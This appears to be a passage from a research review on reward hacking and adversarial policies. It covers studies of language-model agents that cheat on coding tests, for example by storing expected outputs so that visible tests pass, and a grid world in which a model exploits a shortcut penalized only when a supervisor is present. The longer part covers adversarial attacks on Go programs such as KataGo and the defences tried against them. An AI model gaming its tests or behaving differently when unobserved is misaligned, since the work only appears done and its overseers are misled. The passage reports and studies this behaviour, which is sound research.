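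The gap between visible and hidden test scores reflects ordinary programming errors as well as exploitation, so this result may not contradict Pan and colleagues' result, even though it seems to. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler stored the expected outputs in a 2,900-line table, and passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together. A stronger model can therefore have a smaller gap just because it is better at programming.

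Tests that can be passed only by cheating remove this ambiguity. Strong models don't generally look safer on them. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), more capable models usually cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 percent of impossible coding tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones. These models differ in training as well as size, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of size. *EvilGenie* (2025) also warns that a falling rate of hacking on a fixed set of problems might only mean that models now hack on harder problems instead.

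A few experiments come closer to varying size alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained against the same learned reward. The larger model gained less from the training, but the gap between proxy and true scores grew by about the same amount in both. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports hacking scores in a coding environment of 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion.

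In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, the closest match to the classical experiments, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of simple grid worlds. One was a boat race that rewarded crossing arrows in the right direction. At every size, the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow instead of completing laps. In another grid world, a shortcut carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present. True reward rose from near zero in the smallest models to about 25 in the largest, but the proxy reward reached about 40. Çağatan and Zhao think the models failed because they could already read the grid and head for the nearest reward when training began, so they settled on the exploit before trying anything better.

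## Strong agents that lose to weak opponents

In a board game, a reward for winning matches exactly what the designers want, so the agent has no flawed reward to exploit. It can still have a weakness that ordinary opponents never find. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one fixed agent, called the victim. Some adversarial policies beat the strongest Go programs but lose to human amateurs.

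An adversarial policy attacks its victim using only the actions open to any player. Much earlier research on attacks involved tampering with the victim's input directly, for example by changing a few pixels so that a network misreads an image. A pedestrian can't edit the pixels from a car's camera, but can walk in a way that produces an unusual picture.

An adversarial policy wins by exploiting a specific weakness in its victim, not by playing better in general. Suppose a victim in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 percent each. An opponent that always plays paper wins 40 percent of the games and loses 30 percent. But that opponent loses every game to a player who always chooses scissors, and the victim beats the scissors player on average. Researchers look for the same kind of loop in harder games. An adversary that beats the victim but loses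 to players whom the victim beats must be exploiting a specific weakness.

### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, introduced the idea with pairs of simulated robots. The victims had trained by self-play, against old versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million steps. Because a victim's policy $\pi_v$ no longer changes, its behaviour becomes part of the adversary's environment:

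$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_v(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

Here $a$ is the adversary's action, $b$ is the victim's, and $T$ gives the chance of each next state under the game's rules. The adversary therefore faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Gleave and colleagues solved it with PPO in 20 million steps, less than 3 percent of the victim's training.

In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. A normal blocker won 47 percent of the time. The adversary, in the same role, won 86 percent of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

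To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. This made the runner worse against a normal blocker, and it lost 78 percent of those games. But it won 99 percent of its games against the adversary, so the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Strange behavior alone didn't explain the adversary's wins, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of the time.

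Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87 percent to about 10. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the improved runner, it won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner.

Adversaries did much worse in a sumo game between four-legged robots than in one between humanoids. The researchers suggest this is because a humanoid has more joints, so it controls more of the victim's input (24 numbers, compared with 15 for a four-legged robot). That explanation concerns the size of the input, not of the network. A four-legged body may also be harder to topple.

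### The attack on KataGo

These robots were far from human ability, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program. In Go, two players place stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround territory, and a group of stones is removed when it has no empty point next to it. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns by playing against itself and searches before each move, with the amount of search measured in visits. With no search, it plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

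The adversary started from a random network and trained in three ways that differ from self-play:

1. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't simply imitate KataGo.
2. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Ordinary AlphaZero search would have assumed that the opponent plays the way the adversary does.
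3. It first faced an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or to one with more search.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. It was trained with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

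A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a deeper fault. It lures KataGo into surrounding a small group of the adversary's stones with a large ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. A human would see the danger and capture the small group inside the ring first. The table shows how this adversary did against KataGo without the passing rule.

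| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rates are rough because they come from only 50 games each, but the adversary clearly still won most games. Amateurs still beat the adversary, which used only 600 visits and did no better with more.

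The ring also works for human players. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones. A human professional would almost never lose with that lead. Other people have since used rings to beat several more leading programs. The adversary, which loses to amateurs, won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo with no further training.

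Self-play is a likely explanation. If both players misjudge rings in the same way, neither has a reason to build or punish one. KataGo can then rely on a rule that works in nearly all its training games, much as the Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won none of 50 games against a version with just 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, its win rate recovered to 47 percent at 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent at 100,000.

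In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more training, along with two others. They judged each by training new adversaries against the defended agent, because almost any defence can stop a known attack.

| Defended agent | New adversary wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo after a year of ring positions | 65% | 27% |
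| KataGo after about 17 months, with newer attacks added | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against new adversaries | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer in place of the usual network | not reported | 78% |

Adding positions from known attacks to KataGo's training worked against those attacks, cutting one ring adversary's win rate from 65 percent to 3 percent. The next adversary got around this defense by building bigger, more elongated rings. Another attack, which used no ring, led KataGo to needlessly give away two stones in a spot where a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits but was less effective against deeper search.

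In each round of the second defence, a copy of KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary learned to beat the new copy. With enough search, the final copy lost only a few percent of games to the earlier adversaries. It was still vulnerable to the last adversary and to a separate one that had never met the intermediate copies. The separate adversary was trained with less than 5 percent of the computation spent on the defended agent. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original network beat the final copy in 66 percent of games at equal search.

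The third defence tested whether convolution causes the weakness. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, so it might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play, but the ring attack beat it too. They conclude that convolution isn't the cause, but don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would be safe. Their transformer also had far less training than KataGo and needed 32,768 visits to reach top human level.

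A mixed design had seemed more promising. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two ten-block networks on a million human games, one purely convolutional and the other with three transformer blocks. From 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original adversary beat the convolutional network 70 percent of the time and the mixed one 24 percent. Each transformer block has fewer parameters than the block it replaces, so extra parameters don't explain the gain. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and in Tseng and colleagues' experiments new adversaries defeated every defence.

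### Work from 2025 and 2026

Adversaries have also exposed habits that agents learned in self-play in games that aren't purely competitive. In such games, an ordinary adversary can ruin the victim's score by refusing to cooperate, which reveals little about the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a method that rules out such sabotage. In a coin-collecting game, an agent earned 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversary trained this way, which had found that the agent acted as though others would move around it clockwise.

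Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview with KataGo's creator, lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with. KataGo's developers released transformer-based networks in 2026. These networks misread complicated fights less often, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. This improvement in ordinary play doesn't show whether they can resist a newly trained adversary, and the earlier transformer's defeat is a reason for caution.

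### Search, training and network size

Search has been tested most cleanly of the three possible remedies, because researchers can change the number of visits without changing either network. More search helped every time, but by very different amounts. Raising the number of visits from 512 to 4,096 almost stopped one adversary, while a 2,400-fold increase only reduced the original adversary's win rate from 97 percent to 72. Tseng and colleagues' defended agents needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of themselves with a fixed amount of search.

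Search may also help in card games, where players can't see each other's hands. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) trained attackers against ByteRL, a champion program that doesn't search, and they won 90.1 percent of their games. Against Rubin's own agent, which searches over guesses about the hidden cards, attackers won 61.9 percent when it used 16 guesses and 69.3 percent when it used 64. But Rubin's agent also has a different network from ByteRL's, and Rubin didn't attack that network without search, so some of the difference might come from the network. The attackers' higher win rate against 64 guesses also suggests that more search isn't always safer.

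More training hasn't removed the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network of May 2024 had used about 41,500 GPU-days of training, nearly twice as many as the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues attacked. The total compute needed for a successful adversary rose from about 2,200 GPU-days to 3,700, but fell slightly as a share of the victim's training, from 10 percent to 9. Training on attack positions reliably stops a known attack and increases the compute needed to find new ones.

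Nobody has isolated the effect of network size. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo networks with 40 blocks of 256 channels and with 60 blocks of 320, and the larger ones have roughly 2.3 times as many weights. The December 2023 and May 2024 networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked had 18 blocks of 384 channels in a different design, so block and channel counts alone don't show how their size compares. The original adversary had trained against 40-block networks. Its win rate against 60-block networks fell steadily after their training began to include ring positions, so their extra size probably hadn't protected them before that. The adversary had 6 blocks of 96 channels, with roughly one-fiftieth of the weights of the 40-block victim, so an attacker doesn't need a large network. In May 2024 KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with 28 blocks of 512 channels, but Tseng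 and colleagues didn't attack them because doing so would have required more work on their software. Rubin compared networks of 2.5 million and 10 million parameters only for playing strength and found no clear difference.

A proper test would train the same kind of agent at several sizes, then train and tune new adversaries separately against each. On the related problem of altered observations, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a test of 432 attackers on six defended agents, in which the settings that worked best against one agent generally didn't work best against another. If every adversary used the same settings, one network size could look safer just because those settings worked poorly against it. The test would also have to state how it matched search across sizes. If a larger network takes twice as long per position, equal thinking time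 gives it only half as many visits, and it could look less robust for that reason alone.

The weakness therefore persists in every large Go network that researchers have attacked with a newly trained adversary, but whether it grows or shrinks with network size is unknown. Researchers can't infer the answer from playing strength. Neumann and Gros's Oware and Checkers agents got worse at ordinary play as they got larger, whereas KataGo lost to the ring while playing better than any human.
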